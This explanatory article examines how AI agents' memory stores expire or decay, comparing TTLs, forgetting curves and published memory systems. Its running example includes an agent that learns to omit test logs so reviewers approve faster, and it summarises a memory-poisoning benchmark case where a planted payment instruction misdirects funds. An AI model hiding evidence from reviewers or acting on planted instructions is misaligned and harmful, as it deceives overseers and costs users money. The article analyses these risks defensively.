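# Expiry Dates and Decay Schedules for the Stored Memories of AI Agents

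## What it means for an agent's memory to expire or fade

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, in which the model chooses an action (a command, a message or a tool call), reads the result and chooses again. Agents that work on a job for days or months usually keep notes between sessions in a memory store, which is a database or a set of files outside the model's weights. Each entry in the store consists of an item's text and its dates. Some systems delete entries after a set time, and others let them fade according to a formula. Developers adopt these rules to keep the store small and its facts current, and some researchers also propose them as a safety measure.

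Agents need a memory store because a model works only with the text in its context window, which has limited space and carries nothing over from one session to the next. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, describes a debugging assistant that spends a week on one codebase. Without a store, it has to work out the directory layout again every Monday and may retry the fix that crashed the build on Friday. A longer window is a poor substitute for a store. Du cites a result from MemoryArena, a benchmark of interdependent tasks that span several sessions, in which completion fell from over 80% to roughly 45% when the experimenters replaced an agent that had active memory with one that had only a long context. Any rule that deletes entries risks losing some of the benefit of having a store.

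### Four entries in one store

Imagine an agent that deploys software for a company. On a Monday it writes four entries:

- a permission: "I may deploy without sign-off until Friday";
- an environment fact: the address of the staging database, which serves the rehearsal copy of the company's system;
- a lesson: "the migration fails unless backups are paused", a migration being a change to the structure of a database;
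- a risky strategy: "reviewers approve faster when the test log is left out".

Researchers classify entries using terms from the psychology of human memory. An episodic entry records what the agent did or observed, such as a migration crashing on Monday afternoon while a backup was running. A semantic entry states a fact, such as the database address. A procedural entry tells the agent how to do something, as both the lesson and the risky strategy do. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) summarizes the three types as what happened, what is known, and how to act. The permission fits none of these types well, because it reads like a fact but depends on a person's consent. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, puts permissions in a separate category.

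The psychological terms are only labels. Han, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Remember*, warn that compressing or deleting records is the designer's policy choice and not a direct analogue of what a brain does. Many decay formulas borrow the human forgetting curve, but the way people forget is no reason for a database to do the same. Han and colleagues also note that stored procedures can preserve unsafe habits unless someone validates them, which is the problem with the fourth entry.

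### From writing to use

An entry passes through three operations, which Zhang, Bo and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on the Memory Mechanism of Large Language Model based Agents*, call writing, management and reading. In slightly simplified notation:

next action = LLM( R( P( M, W(last action, its result) ), context ) )

W turns what has just happened into an entry. P integrates that entry into the existing store M, and may merge, summarise or delete entries in the process. R selects the stored entries that are relevant to the next step, usually by similarity of meaning, and the model acts on them.

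For example, a colleague sends the agent the database address on Monday, and the agent records it in one dated line (W). The memory software finds no existing entry on the same subject, so it files the line (P). On Thursday the agent is given the task of testing a release on staging. The software compares the task with the entries, selects the address and perhaps a few others, and places them in the model's context (R), a step called retrieval. The model then issues a command that contains the address. No step requires anyone to check that the database is still there.

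An agent can forget a memory by deleting it from the store or by keeping it there and skipping it during retrieval. According to *AMV-L* (2026), a paper on the running costs of agent memory, many deployed systems treat everything they keep as eligible for retrieval, and so don't separate the two. *What Should an Agent Forget?* (Li and Li, 2026) describes a system that does. It archives every observation and assembles a separate selection for each question, because a record of someone's old employer gives the wrong answer to "where does she work?" but the right one to "where did she work before?"

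### The rules, tried on one entry

Suppose the team moves the staging database on day 20. From then on, the agent has a stale entry, meaning one that was true when the agent wrote it but no longer is.

A time-to-live, or TTL, is a fixed period after which the system deletes an entry or stops retrieving it. Most agent frameworks manage memory this way, according to *AMV-L*. Suppose an agent stores a database's address with a TTL of 30 days, and the team moves the database after 20. The agent then has a wrong address for ten days, and after that it has none. If the team doesn't move the database, the agent still loses a correct address on day 30.

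A decay schedule lowers an entry's strength or rank as time passes. The simplest kind has a half-life, the time it takes for strength to fall by half. For example, a person's address stored with a half-life of ten days has strength 1 on the day of writing, 0.5 on day 10, 0.25 on day 20 and 0.125 on day 30. The schedule gives the same values whether or not the person moves house on day 20.

The effect of a low strength depends on whether the system uses hard or soft forgetting. Hard forgetting deletes the entry once its strength falls below a threshold, which in this example happens shortly after day 33 if the threshold is 0.1. Soft forgetting only ranks the entry lower, so a newer entry with the new address would rank above it. But if no other entry mentions the staging database, the old address may still rank first two months later, with a strength near 0.01, because the ranking only compares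 entries in the store.

Hard forgetting can leave the deleted information recoverable. *MemCut* (2026), a benchmark built on 456 hand-designed secrets, tests what happens when a user asks an agent to forget something. Removing the record that states a secret can leave ordinary records that together still reveal it. Similarly, if the deployment agent deletes the address but keeps an episodic log of its old commands, the address is still in the log.

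Some systems strengthen an entry or restart its clock each time the agent retrieves it, on the idea that entries in use are worth keeping. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026), a conceptual proposal, adopts a decay formula that counts time from the last successful retrieval rather than from the date of writing. Entries that fall below a freshness threshold are archived or removed. But frequent retrieval shows only that the agent keeps needing an answer, and is no evidence that the stored one is right. An agent that deploys every day retrieves the database's address every day, so the entry stays near full strength on day 20 and on day 300, even if the database has moved.

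Supersession replaces or invalidates an entry because newer information contradicts it, whatever the entry's age. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), another survey, classes this as updating and distinguishes it from forgetting, which removes outdated, redundant or low-value material whether or not newer information contradicts it. Some systems overwrite the old entry, while Zep, a memory system that stores facts as a graph with dates, keeps the old fact and marks it as no longer valid. In the database address example, supersession can act on day 20 itself, ten days before the TTL expires, but if news of the move never reaches the store, the old address remains indefinitely.

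Supersession also requires matching a new entry to the one it replaces. Li and Li point out that recency alone is not enough to distinguish a replacement from a complement. For example, a newer note about the version of the database software running on staging may concern the same database as an earlier note without replacing it.

### Why one clock does not fit all four

The permission should end on Friday, the date given in its text, or earlier if the person who gave it changes their mind. Using the permission should not extend it. Renewal on access works especially badly here, because an agent that deploys daily would keep renewing the permission into the following week. Lowering the permission's rank is not enough either, because the agent can mistake an expired permission for a current one if it still appears in the context. Few of the works covered by *Always-On Agents* deal with permissions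 directly, and those that do offer ways to grant and check them but almost none to expire them. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a related case, in which a project assistant keeps following a superseded policy after a collaborator has lost access to a restricted file.

The address should last until the database moves, but nobody can tell from the entry when that will happen. An ideal rule would invalidate the address when the database moves, or have the agent test the connection before relying on it.

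The lesson about backups should survive until someone fixes the migration tool, which may never happen. Migrations may be rare, so a rule that deletes old or seldom-retrieved entries could remove the lesson before it is needed again. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* likewise warns that dropping the least recently used items can erase knowledge that an agent rarely needs but cannot do without. But the lesson may be false, because the migration may have failed for some other reason. Du describes an agent that wrongly concludes that a certain call to a service always fails, so it stops making the call and never gets the evidence that would correct it. He proposes retiring such conclusions after a set period if nothing has confirmed them. An ideal rule would keep confirmed lessons and retest unconfirmed ones.

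The risky strategy of leaving out the test log should never have been stored, and an ideal rule would delete it on the first day because of its content. Reviewers may well approve faster without the log, in which case no later observation contradicts the entry and supersession never removes it. If the strategy works, the agent has reason to retrieve it at every review, and renewal on access strengthens it each time.

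No single TTL suits all three memories. A TTL of four days suits the permission, but it probably deletes the lesson before the next migration and leaves the risky strategy in use for the rest of the week. A TTL of a year keeps the lesson long enough, but it also keeps the permission for almost a year too long. Du calls rules of the form "expire records older than *d* days" predictable and easy to debug, but criticizes them for ignoring context.

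The obvious fix is to give each entry its own decay rate. In *Caching for the Future*, Bhandari, Wadhwani and colleagues (2026) support this with three facts about a user: a profession may hold for years, a morning's meeting room is out of date by the afternoon, and the name of the code branch a programmer is working on may be out of date by lunchtime. Their system uses a language model to classify each memory when it arrives and set its decay rate by type. That would let the permission fade fast and the lesson slowly, but it still would not make the address expire on day 20. It would also probably put the lesson and the risky strategy on the same slow schedule, since both are instructions for getting something done.

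### Three purposes of forgetting

*FSFM* (Gu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a framework for selective forgetting, sets out three purposes that recur across this literature. The first is to reduce costs and improve retrieval, since a smaller store costs less to keep and search and has fewer greetings, duplicates and dead ends to crowd out useful entries. The second is to keep facts current, because, as Du notes, recalling a stale fact can be worse than recalling nothing. The third is safety, since forgetting may remove private data, entries that an attacker planted (memory poisoning), and unwanted habits or strategies.

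Evidence that a method serves one of these purposes does not show that it serves another. Deleting 90% of entries at random would shrink the store but would not, on average, change the share of entries that are stale. A perfect system for replacing outdated addresses would keep the risky strategy, because the strategy is not outdated.

*FSFM* itself shows how easily the different purposes of forgetting can be confused. Gu and colleagues report that selective forgetting improved access efficiency by 8.49%, raised the signal-to-noise ratio of stored content by 29.2% and eliminated 100% of security risks. But their framework contains several mechanisms, including passive decay, in which an entry's strength falls with the time since it was last reinforced, and active deletion, which removes specific content on explicit criteria such as a user's request or a security rule. *Deep Research* (2025),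 a survey of research agents, makes the same distinction between passive and active forgetting. The security result depends on finding and removing dangerous content whatever its age, so even if the 100% figure is accurate, it does not support expiring memories on a timer.

The purposes can also conflict. Deleting the lesson about backups does little harm if storage is the only measure, but that lesson may be the most valuable entry in the store during the next migration.

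### What different kinds of evidence can show

A mathematical model can be used to calculate how long an entry survives under a given formula, or which TTL would be best if facts changed at a known rate. The calculated TTL is only as good as the assumed rate. An argument, such as the one that forgetting keeps an agent from building up risky knowledge about itself, can identify a mechanism and the conditions it needs, but cannot establish how often those conditions hold. The documentation of shipped products shows which rules companies offer and what the default periods are. A default of 30 days is evidence that a developer chose that period, but not that the choice benefits anyone.

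Controlled experiments run the same agent on the same tasks with and without a rule, so any difference can be attributed to the rule. Their findings depend on what they count and which conditions they compare. They may count completed tasks, answers that rely on outdated entries, or unsafe actions. Some of these unsafe actions come from temporal memory contamination, a rise in unsafe behaviour as ordinary, non-hostile memories accumulate over many tasks. If unsafe behaviour falls when an experimenter empties the whole store, the memories contributed to it. An experiment would have to include a 30-day timer to show whether the timer removes the harmful memories and spares useful ones, such as the lesson about backups.

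## How decay schedules are computed

Several agent memories use a decay curve based on the work of Hermann Ebbinghaus, a German psychologist who completed a series of experiments on forgetting in 1880, with himself as the only subject. He learned lists of nonsense syllables until he could recite them, waited between 20 minutes and 31 days, and then relearned them. He measured savings, the share of the original effort that he no longer needed when relearning a list. If a list took 25 repetitions to learn and 20 to relearn, the savings were 5 out of 25, or 20%.

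Murre and Dros (2015) repeated Ebbinghaus's experiment in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve*. Dros was the subject and spent about 70 hours learning and relearning syllables based on Dutch sound patterns.

| Delay | Savings, Ebbinghaus | Savings, Dros |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 0.582 | 0.472 |
| 1 hour | 0.442 | 0.373 |
| 9 hours | 0.358 | 0.276 |
| 1 day | 0.337 | 0.317 |
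| 2 days | 0.278 | 0.230 |
| 6 days | 0.254 | 0.168 |
| 31 days | 0.211 | 0.041 |

Savings drop steeply in the first hour and then level off. Dros saved much less than Ebbinghaus after 31 days, possibly because he had to learn all the lists for that delay in a short period near the start of the experiment. Two subjects in an earlier German replication saved 0.258 and 0.201 at the same delay. The general shape of the curve has held up, though the evidence comes from only four people.

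### Exponential or power law

Ebbinghaus's data don't follow an exponential curve, which loses the same fraction in every equal stretch of time and so has a single half-life. Between 20 minutes and one hour, his savings fell from 0.582 to 0.442, a half-life of about 100 minutes. At that rate he would have had almost nothing left after a day, but he still saved a third of the work of relearning. Between day 1 and day 31, the half-life was about 44 days.

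A power law has the form t^(−a), where t is the delay and a sets the steepness. It loses the same fraction each time the delay doubles, so the loss per day keeps shrinking. Ebbinghaus himself proposed a kind of power function in 1880 and a logarithmic formula in 1885:

Q = 1.84 / ((log t)^1.25 + 1.84)

Here Q is savings, t is the delay in minutes, and the logarithm has base 10. He described the formula as only shorthand for his own results. Murre and Dros fitted several functions to the data from all four subjects, and a single exponential did far worse than the others on every data set.

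Psychologists still disagree about which curve best describes forgetting. Most studies favour a power law, according to *Retroactive interference model of forgetting*. *Memory from nonsense syllables to novels* (Radvansky, Parra and Doolen, 2024), a survey of 916 data sets, describes an earlier review in which Rubin and Wenzel tested 105 two-parameter functions on 210 data sets. The plain exponential was not among the four best, which were a logarithm, a power function, an exponential in the square root of time, and a hyperbola in the square root of time.

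Defenders of the exponential reply that averaging can produce a power law where none exists. Suppose one person forgets with a half-life of an hour and another with a half-life of a month. Their average falls fast at first, then slowly once the first person has forgotten everything. *On the time course of short-term forgetting*, a study of the sense of balance, found that the power function's error was on average 31% larger than the exponential's for individual subjects, but that the difference almost vanished when the researchers fitted one curve to the pooled data. By contrast, *Between the lines*, a study of how people remember a story, found that the power function fit better for both individuals and the group. Murre and Dros point out that even one person's curve can average over items learned unequally well, since Ebbinghaus knew the syllables at the ends of a list better than those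 in the middle.

The averaging argument implies that a store in which each entry fades exponentially at its own rate could look like a power law overall. An exponential is therefore a defensible choice for a single entry, though it is not the curve that Ebbinghaus found.

In *Reflections of the Environment in Memory* (1991), Anderson and Schooler asked why forgetting follows the curve it does. They examined text from the *New York Times*, parents' speech and email. For the newspaper, they calculated how likely a word was to appear on day 101, given the number of days since it last appeared. The probability fell along a power curve, much as memory does. It also depended on how often the word had appeared before and how those appearances were spaced. They concluded that human memory has adapted to these patterns and makes available what a person is likely to need. An agent's software also has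 to predict which entries will be useful, and this is a better reason to give it a decay schedule than resemblance to a brain.

### Two formulas from 2023

Zhong, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *MemoryBank*, designed a memory for companion chatbots. They calculate an entry's retention as

R = e^(−t/S)

where R is the fraction that remains, t is the time since the chatbot stored or last recalled the entry, S is the entry's strength, and e is about 2.718. S starts at 1. Each recall adds 1 to S and sets t back to 0, so the entry returns to full retention and then fades more slowly than before.

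The half-life is S × ln 2. If t is in days, a new entry has a half-life of 0.69 days, and its retention is 0.37 after one day and 0.05 after three. After nine recalls, S is 10 and the half-life is 6.9 days.

Zhong and colleagues present the formula as Ebbinghaus's curve, although Ebbinghaus proposed no such equation and his data fit it badly. They do acknowledge that their model is exploratory and highly simplified. They say they chose it because a companion seems more natural if it forgets minor things from long ago, but that reason doesn't apply to an agent that deploys software.

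*Generative Agents* (2023) describes 25 simulated characters living in a small town, each with a complete record of what it has observed. The software never deletes from this record. It ranks the entries by a score:

score = a₁ × recency + a₂ × importance + a₃ × relevance

The constants a₁, a₂ and a₃ are weights. Recency is 0.995^h, where h is the number of game hours since the software last retrieved the entry. It halves about every 138 game hours (ln 0.5 / ln 0.995), a little under six game days. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that a language model assigns when the entry is written. Relevance measures how close the entry's meaning is to the current situation.

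Before adding the three parts, the software rescales each one so that the lowest value in the store becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. As a result, the 138-hour half-life affects how far apart entries rank but doesn't limit how long any of them lasts. For example, if a store has three entries, last retrieved one, two and three hours ago, their nearly equal raw recency values of 0.995, 0.990 and 0.985 become 1, 0.5 and 0. If the agent is then idle for a month, all three raw values shrink by the same factor, so the rescaled values don't change.

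This kind of ranking can keep an entry available that a deletion rule would remove. Suppose the deployment agent hasn't needed its lesson about pausing backups for a year. The lesson's recency score is probably 0, but when the agent plans a migration, the lesson may have the highest relevance score in the store, and that may be enough to bring it into the context. Its importance score may not help. *Generative Agents* prompts the model to rate how poignant a memory is, with a break-up as an example of a 10, and a note about database backups would presumably score low.

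### FadeMem's two layers

Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *FadeMem*, divide the store into a long-term and a short-term layer with different curves. An entry's strength is

v(t) = v(0) × e^(−λ(t − τ)^β)

- v is the strength, between 0 and 1, and v(0) is its starting value.
- t is the current time and τ is the time at which the agent wrote the entry, both in days.
- λ is the decay rate.
- β is the shape of the curve, set to 0.8 in the long-term layer and 1.2 in the short-term layer.

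The rate depends on the entry's importance I through λ = λ_base × e^(−μI). The base rate λ_base is 0.1, and μ determines how much importance slows the decay. Solving for the time at which strength has halved gives a half-life of (ln 2 / λ)^(1/β). At zero importance λ is 0.1, so the half-life is 6.93^1.25, or 11.25 days, in the long-term layer and 6.93^0.833, or 5.02 days, in the short-term layer. An entry that starts at full strength, and that nobody retrieves, fades as follows:

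| Days since writing | Long-term layer | Short-term layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| 30 | 0.22 | 0.003 |
| 90 | 0.03 | almost 0 |

The half-lives of the two layers differ by a factor of about two, but after 30 days their strengths differ by a factor of about 80, mostly because of the shape parameter. In the long-term layer, the rate of loss falls from about 8% a day on day 1 to 4% a day on day 30, while in the short-term layer it rises from 12% to 24% a day. Wei and colleagues describe their curves as consistent with Ebbinghaus's, but the rate of loss in his curve fell over time, which is true only of their long-term layer.

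An entry's importance is a weighted sum of its relevance to the recent context, how often the agent has accessed it, and how recently the agent wrote it. The access term is f/(1 + f), where f is the number of accesses, so one access gives 0.5 and nine give 0.9. In practice the system gives recent accesses more weight than old ones. An entry moves to the long-term layer when its importance reaches 0.7 and back to the short-term layer when its importance drops below 0.3. The gap between the two thresholds stops entries from repeatedly switching layers.

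The half-life of 11.25 days is for a long-term entry with zero importance, which the system would not normally have because such entries belong in the short-term layer. If μ were 1, a long-term entry with an importance of 0.7 would have a half-life of about 27 days.

Retrieval doesn't restart FadeMem's clock, which runs from the date of writing. Instead, each access raises the strength from v to

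v + Δv × (1 − v) × e^(−n/N)

where Δv is the basic size of the boost, n is the number of recent accesses, and N controls how quickly further accesses lose their effect. The system deletes an entry when its strength falls below a threshold or when it has been dormant for too many days.

Repetition can also slow decay through merging. A language model may merge several entries that have similar meanings and dates, and the merged entry decays at the base rate divided by 1 + log(number of entries merged). If the logarithm is natural, five merged notes of zero importance in the long-term layer would have a half-life of about 37 days instead of 11. An agent that writes down the same trick after every review could therefore end up with one long-lasting version of it.

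FadeMem also has a form of supersession. When a language model judges that a new entry contradicts an old one, the system multiplies the old entry's strength by e^(−ρd), where ρ sets how strongly the old entry is suppressed and d is the age gap between the two entries as a fraction of a fixed window, capped at 1. Suppose ρ is 2 and the window is 30 days. If the agent learns of the staging database's move 20 days after storing the old address, the old entry keeps 26% of its strength. But if the agent stored a wrong address and a colleague corrects it the next day, the wrong entry keeps 94%. The age gap is little evidence of which entry is right, so the formula is weakest against mistakes that someone catches early.

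Wei and colleagues report that the complete system cut storage by 45% in their tests, but decay, merging and conflict handling all contributed to its performance.

### SuperLocalMemory's thresholds

*SuperLocalMemory V3.3* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a memory system for coding agents, uses the same retention formula as MemoryBank, e^(−t/S), and also attributes it to Ebbinghaus. But it computes S differently, as a weighted sum of the entry's importance, the number of times it has been confirmed, its emotional salience, and the logarithm of one plus the number of accesses. Because of the logarithm, each access adds less to S than the one before. A minimum value keeps S above zero.

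Retention R then determines the entry's state:

| Retention | State | Precision of the stored embedding |
|---|---|---|
| above 0.8 | active | 32 bits |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | warm | 8 bits |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | cold | 4 bits |
| 0.05 to 0.2 | archive | 2 bits |
| 0.05 or less | forgotten | none |

An embedding is a list of numbers that the software uses to compare meanings. In this design, a fading entry takes up less space and becomes harder to match before it disappears, but the current release stores all embeddings at full precision by default.

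Bhardwaj simulated 170 facts over 30 days. Facts accessed daily reached an S of 11.28 hours, which gives a half-life of 7.8 hours. They would enter the archive about 18 hours after their last access and count as forgotten after 34. At those settings, a fact that a developer uses every working day would be forgotten by Sunday morning. Facts accessed every three days had an S of 6.67 hours and would count as forgotten after 20 hours, well before their next access. Bhardwaj still reports their retention at day 30, so the simulation evidently did not delete facts when they reached that point.

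The system also adjusts the decay rate 1/S for the trustworthiness of whoever created the entry:

adjusted rate = (1/S) × (1 + 2 × (1 − trust))

Trust runs from 0 to 1. An entry from a source with zero trust decays three times as fast as one from a fully trusted source, so at an S of 11.28 hours it lasts 11 hours instead of 34. This could shorten the life of entries that an outsider planted. It would not affect the deployment agent's risky strategy, because the agent wrote that entry itself.

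### The Weibull form

All of these curves belong to one family. Lam and colleagues take their decay formula from a 2025 paper by Huang and others, who used the Weibull function:

w = e^(−(Δτ/η)^κ)

Here w is the entry's relevance and Δτ is the time since its last successful retrieval. The scale η is the time at which w has fallen to 1/e, or 0.37. The shape κ determines when the loss comes. Below 1, an entry loses strength quickly at first and then more slowly. Above 1, the rate of loss grows with age. At exactly 1 the curve is an ordinary exponential. Rewriting the other formulas in this form makes them easier to compare:

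| System | Shape κ | Scale η | Clock counts from |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemoryBank | 1 | S, starting at 1 | last recall |
| Generative Agents | 1 | 8.3 game days | last retrieval |
| FadeMem, long-term, zero importance | 0.8 | 17.8 days | writing |
| FadeMem, short-term, zero importance | 1.2 | 6.8 days | writing |
| SuperLocalMemory | 1 | S (1.7 to 11.3 hours in the simulation) | last access |

Radvansky and colleagues' description implies that κ is 0.5 for the square-root exponential, which did well in Rubin and Wenzel's review. None of these agent systems uses a value that low.

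Lam and colleagues apply their freshness threshold when the agent reads from its store. The filter blocks the retrieval of any entry below the threshold, but an entry's clock restarts only when the system retrieves it. Once an entry falls below the threshold, the agent can't retrieve it again, however relevant it becomes, unless some other process restores it.

### What renewal on access does

Suppose a system uses R = e^(−t/S), restarts the clock at each retrieval, and deletes an entry when R falls below a threshold q. Taking logarithms, e^(−t/S) is below q when

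t > S × ln(1/q)

An entry retrieved at least once every S × ln(1/q) days therefore never expires. For a fixed S, the schedule is equivalent to a TTL of that length that restarts at each use. The Weibull form gives the same result with a limit of η × (ln(1/q))^(1/κ).

With S at 1 day and q at 0.05, SuperLocalMemory's threshold for forgetting, the limit is ln 20, or about 3 days. The deployment agent uses its risky strategy at every daily review, so that entry never gets near the limit. The expired permission and the old staging address are also used daily, so they survive too. The agent needs the lesson about backups only once a year, so the system deletes it after three days, and the next migration fails.

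Retrievals are less regular in real use, but this doesn't change the results much. Assume that they come at random times and that each one increases S by 1, as in MemoryBank. (Zhong and colleagues describe a lower or higher probability of forgetting, so the fixed threshold is an addition to their model.) If the agent retrieves the risky strategy once a day on average, the chance that the first gap exceeds three days is about 5%. The next gap would have to exceed six days, which has a 0.25% chance of happening, and later expiries are even less likely. The strategy therefore has about a 95% chance of never expiring. A lesson that the agent needs once a year on average has a less than 1% chance of surviving even the first gap.

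Because S grows with each recall, MemoryBank's rule also protects an entry long after the agent stops using it. A year of daily recalls raises S to 366, and the entry would then take about three years to fall to 0.05. If a manager persuades the agent to include the test log again, the old strategy can still be retrieved throughout that time, and a single retrieval restarts the three years.

Raising S from the start doesn't solve the problem. Keeping an unused lesson for a year requires an S of at least 122 days. That setting would also keep the risky strategy, the old address and the expired permission for a year without use.

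FadeMem measures an entry's age from the date it was written, but regular use protects entries in this system too. Suppose an entry loses 4% of its strength a day, the rate for the long-term layer at day 30, and each daily access closes a tenth of the gap to full strength. If those rates stayed constant, the entry's strength would settle at about 0.74, but the rate of loss keeps falling as the entry ages.

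Each of these schedules favors entries that are used, whether or not they are true or safe. A language model's importance rating might reflect danger if the model were prompted to consider it, but *Generative Agents* prompts the model to rate poignancy. SuperLocalMemory's count of confirmations comes closest to a test of truth. Restarting the clock only when something confirms an entry would be better than restarting it at every retrieval. The wrong address could then expire, since a failed connection wouldn't confirm it, but the risky strategy would still survive because every quick approval would confirm it.

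### How far the comparison with human memory holds

Anderson and Schooler's finding supports ranking entries by how recently and how often the agent has used them, but only for predicting what it will use next. A word that appeared recently in a newspaper is likely to appear again whether or not the story was accurate, so the ranking doesn't measure accuracy. The probability of need also doesn't account for the harm from forgetting an entry, which is high for the lesson about backups.

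Agent memory also has a feedback loop that the newspaper data lack. The software retrieves an entry partly because it has a high score, and the retrieval then raises the score. A reader who remembers a word does not cause the *New York Times* to print it. The access count therefore partly measures the software's own earlier choices, and it may include times when the model saw the entry but ignored it.

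The choice of an exponential matters most for rarely used entries. Ebbinghaus's 1885 formula, extended well beyond the 31 days he tested, gives savings of 0.17 after a year. MemoryBank's formula with S at 1 day gives e^(−365), which is effectively zero. With a deletion threshold of 0.05, the lesson about backups would still be stored after a year under Ebbinghaus's formula but would be deleted within three days under MemoryBank's. Not every human forgetting curve would preserve it, since Dros's savings were already below 0.05 after 31 days. A slower curve would also preserve the old address and the risky strategy.

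Ebbinghaus also studied nonsense syllables, which suited his purpose but not a deployment agent's. Nonsense syllables can't go out of date, and remembering them harms nobody, so his results describe how much a person retains but don't show what a person ought to forget. His measure relies on people relearning a list faster even when they seem to have forgotten it. An agent that deletes its only copy of the lesson about backups has no such advantage, and has to break the migration again to relearn it.

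## How long a remembered permission or environment fact can be trusted

Decay schedules count the time since an agent wrote or last retrieved an entry, but whether the entry is still true depends on how often facts of its kind change. A team that knows roughly how often its permissions and addresses change can calculate how long an agent should rely on each.

### A lifetime calculated from the rate of change

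Assume that a fact is equally likely to change on any day, however old it is. If h is the average number of changes per day, the chance that the fact still holds t days after someone last confirmed it is

P(still true) = e^(−ht)

The curve has the same shape as MemoryBank's, but h describes the world, whereas MemoryBank's S depends on how often the chatbot has recalled the entry.

If the agent can tolerate a chance ε that an entry is stale, it has to stop relying on the entry when 1 − e^(−ht) reaches ε. Solving for t gives

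longest lifetime = −ln(1 − ε) / h

For a limit of 5%, −ln(0.95) is 0.051, so the lifetime is about a twentieth of the average time between changes. The table applies the formula to three of the deployment agent's entries, using assumed rates of change.

| Entry | Average time between changes | Lifetime at 5% | Lifetime at 1% | Chance of staleness on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to deploy | 90 days | 4.6 days | 0.9 days | 28% |
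| Database address | 1 year | 19 days | 3.7 days | 8% |
| Lesson about backups | 3 years | 56 days | 11 days | 3% |

When an entry's lifetime ends, it is better to check the entry than to delete it. If lifetimes are set to end when an entry has a 5% chance of being stale, deleting every expired entry would remove 19 correct ones for each stale one. The lesson about backups is the clearest example of this waste, because the agent won't need it for a year, and even then it has a 72% chance of being correct. An entry that passes the check should get a full new lifetime, because under a constant rate of change an old fact is no more likely to change tomorrow than a new one. Retrieving an entry without checking it should not extend its lifetime.

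The formula also assumes that the entry was true when the agent wrote it. If the chance of that was p, the chance that the entry still holds at age t is p × e^(−ht). If p is 0.97, the permission's lifetime drops from 4.6 days to 1.9. If p is below 0.95, no lifetime can meet the 5% limit.

### Where a constant rate misleads

Changes often come in bursts. Suppose a company moves its databases only during a two-week overhaul each year, and each address changes once on average in that time. During the overhaul, the chance that an address is stale reaches 5% after 17 hours, so a lifetime of 19 days is far too long. Nothing moves in the other 50 weeks, so the same lifetime causes needless checks. Because the moves happen around the same time, a failed connection to one database is a good reason to recheck the other addresses, whatever their age.

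An average can also combine two kinds of entry with very different lifetimes. If half of a company's permissions last 10 days on average and the other half last 170, the overall average is still 90 days, but about 20% of them are stale after 4.6 days instead of 5%. Nearly all of the stale permissions come from the short-lived half.

Some facts have a known end date. The deployment permission holds until Friday, when its chance of being true drops to zero in one step. A calculated lifetime of 4.6 days that starts on Monday morning happens to end late on Friday night. If the manager gives the same permission on Thursday, the calculated lifetime ends on Monday night, three days too late. The software should use the end date or the calculated lifetime, whichever comes first, because the manager may still change her mind before Friday.

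*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks on agent memory, illustrates what can happen when an agent loses the end date. An attacker puts a payment instruction into a supplier's onboarding document, which describes the instruction as a temporary procedure valid through June 30. The agent reviews the document on May 30 and stores the payment details as a supplier preference, without the end date. On July 13 it uses the entry to process an invoice and sends the money to an obsolete account.

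A 30-day TTL would have removed that entry on June 29, and a 60-day TTL would have kept it until July 29, so a fixed period prevents the error only by luck. If the software stored the end date in a separate field and enforced it, the July payment would not go to the old account. Enforcing the date would not make the instruction legitimate, though, and the agent could still misdirect a payment in June.

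The model also fails when a permission is revoked after an incident. If one of the agent's deployments takes the company's website down, the manager will probably withdraw the permission within the hour, however recently she gave it. Here the agent's use of the permission causes the change. The entry is also most likely to be stale when an unauthorized deployment would do the most harm, so an average risk of 5% can understate the expected damage.

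h may be close to zero for the risky strategy of leaving out the test log, so the formula gives that strategy a very long lifetime.

### Refreshing on a schedule or checking at each use

A limit such as 5% takes no account of what a check costs or how much harm a mistake does. Let c be the cost of one check, k the cost of acting once on a stale entry, and r the number of uses a day. If the agent refreshes the entry every T days, the checks cost c/T a day. The chance of staleness rises from zero just after a refresh to about hT just before the next, so it averages hT/2, and stale uses cost krhT/2 a day. In total,

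cost per day ≈ c/T + krhT/2

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is least when the two are equal, which happens at

T = √(2c / (krh))

Suppose each check carries a penalty of 1 unit and each unauthorized deployment a penalty of 100. The agent deploys twice a day, and the permission changes every 90 days on average. The best fixed interval between checks is then 0.95 days, with an expected penalty of 2.1 units a day. Checking at every use brings the penalty to 2.0 units a day and leaves almost no stale uses. Checking every 4.6 days, the lifetime set by the 5% limit, would raise it to about 5.3 units a day.

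Under this model, checking at every use is cheaper whenever r is below 2kh/c, which is 2.2 uses a day in this example. Different costs give very different answers:

| Case | c | k | Best refresh interval | Cost per day, refreshing | Cost per day, checking every use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission, automatic check | 1 | 100 | 0.95 days | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Permission, a mistake is very costly | 1 | 10,000 | 2.3 hours | 21 | 2.0 |
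| Permission, each check interrupts a manager | 20 | 100 | 4.2 days | 9.4 | 40 |
| Database address, a mistake is cheap | 1 | 5 | 8.5 days | 0.2 | 2.0 |

All four cases assume two uses a day and an address that changes once a year on average. The third row is the difficult case for permissions because, if the only way to check is to ask a person, asking every time costs four times as much as refreshing every four days. A team can avoid this by recording permissions where software can look them up, which lowers the cost of a check to that in the first row.

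### Hints, leases and tokens

Engineers met the same problem when computers began to keep local copies of data that other machines could change. In the Domain Name System, which translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses, a name server gives each address a time to live (TTL), and other computers reuse their copy for that long. Because the address may change in the meantime, the copy is only a hint, and something other than the TTL has to detect and correct any error, as Gray and Cheriton (1989) explain in *Leases*. That works well for the staging database, because a failed connection usually reveals that the address is wrong, but it works badly if a different database now answers at the old address.

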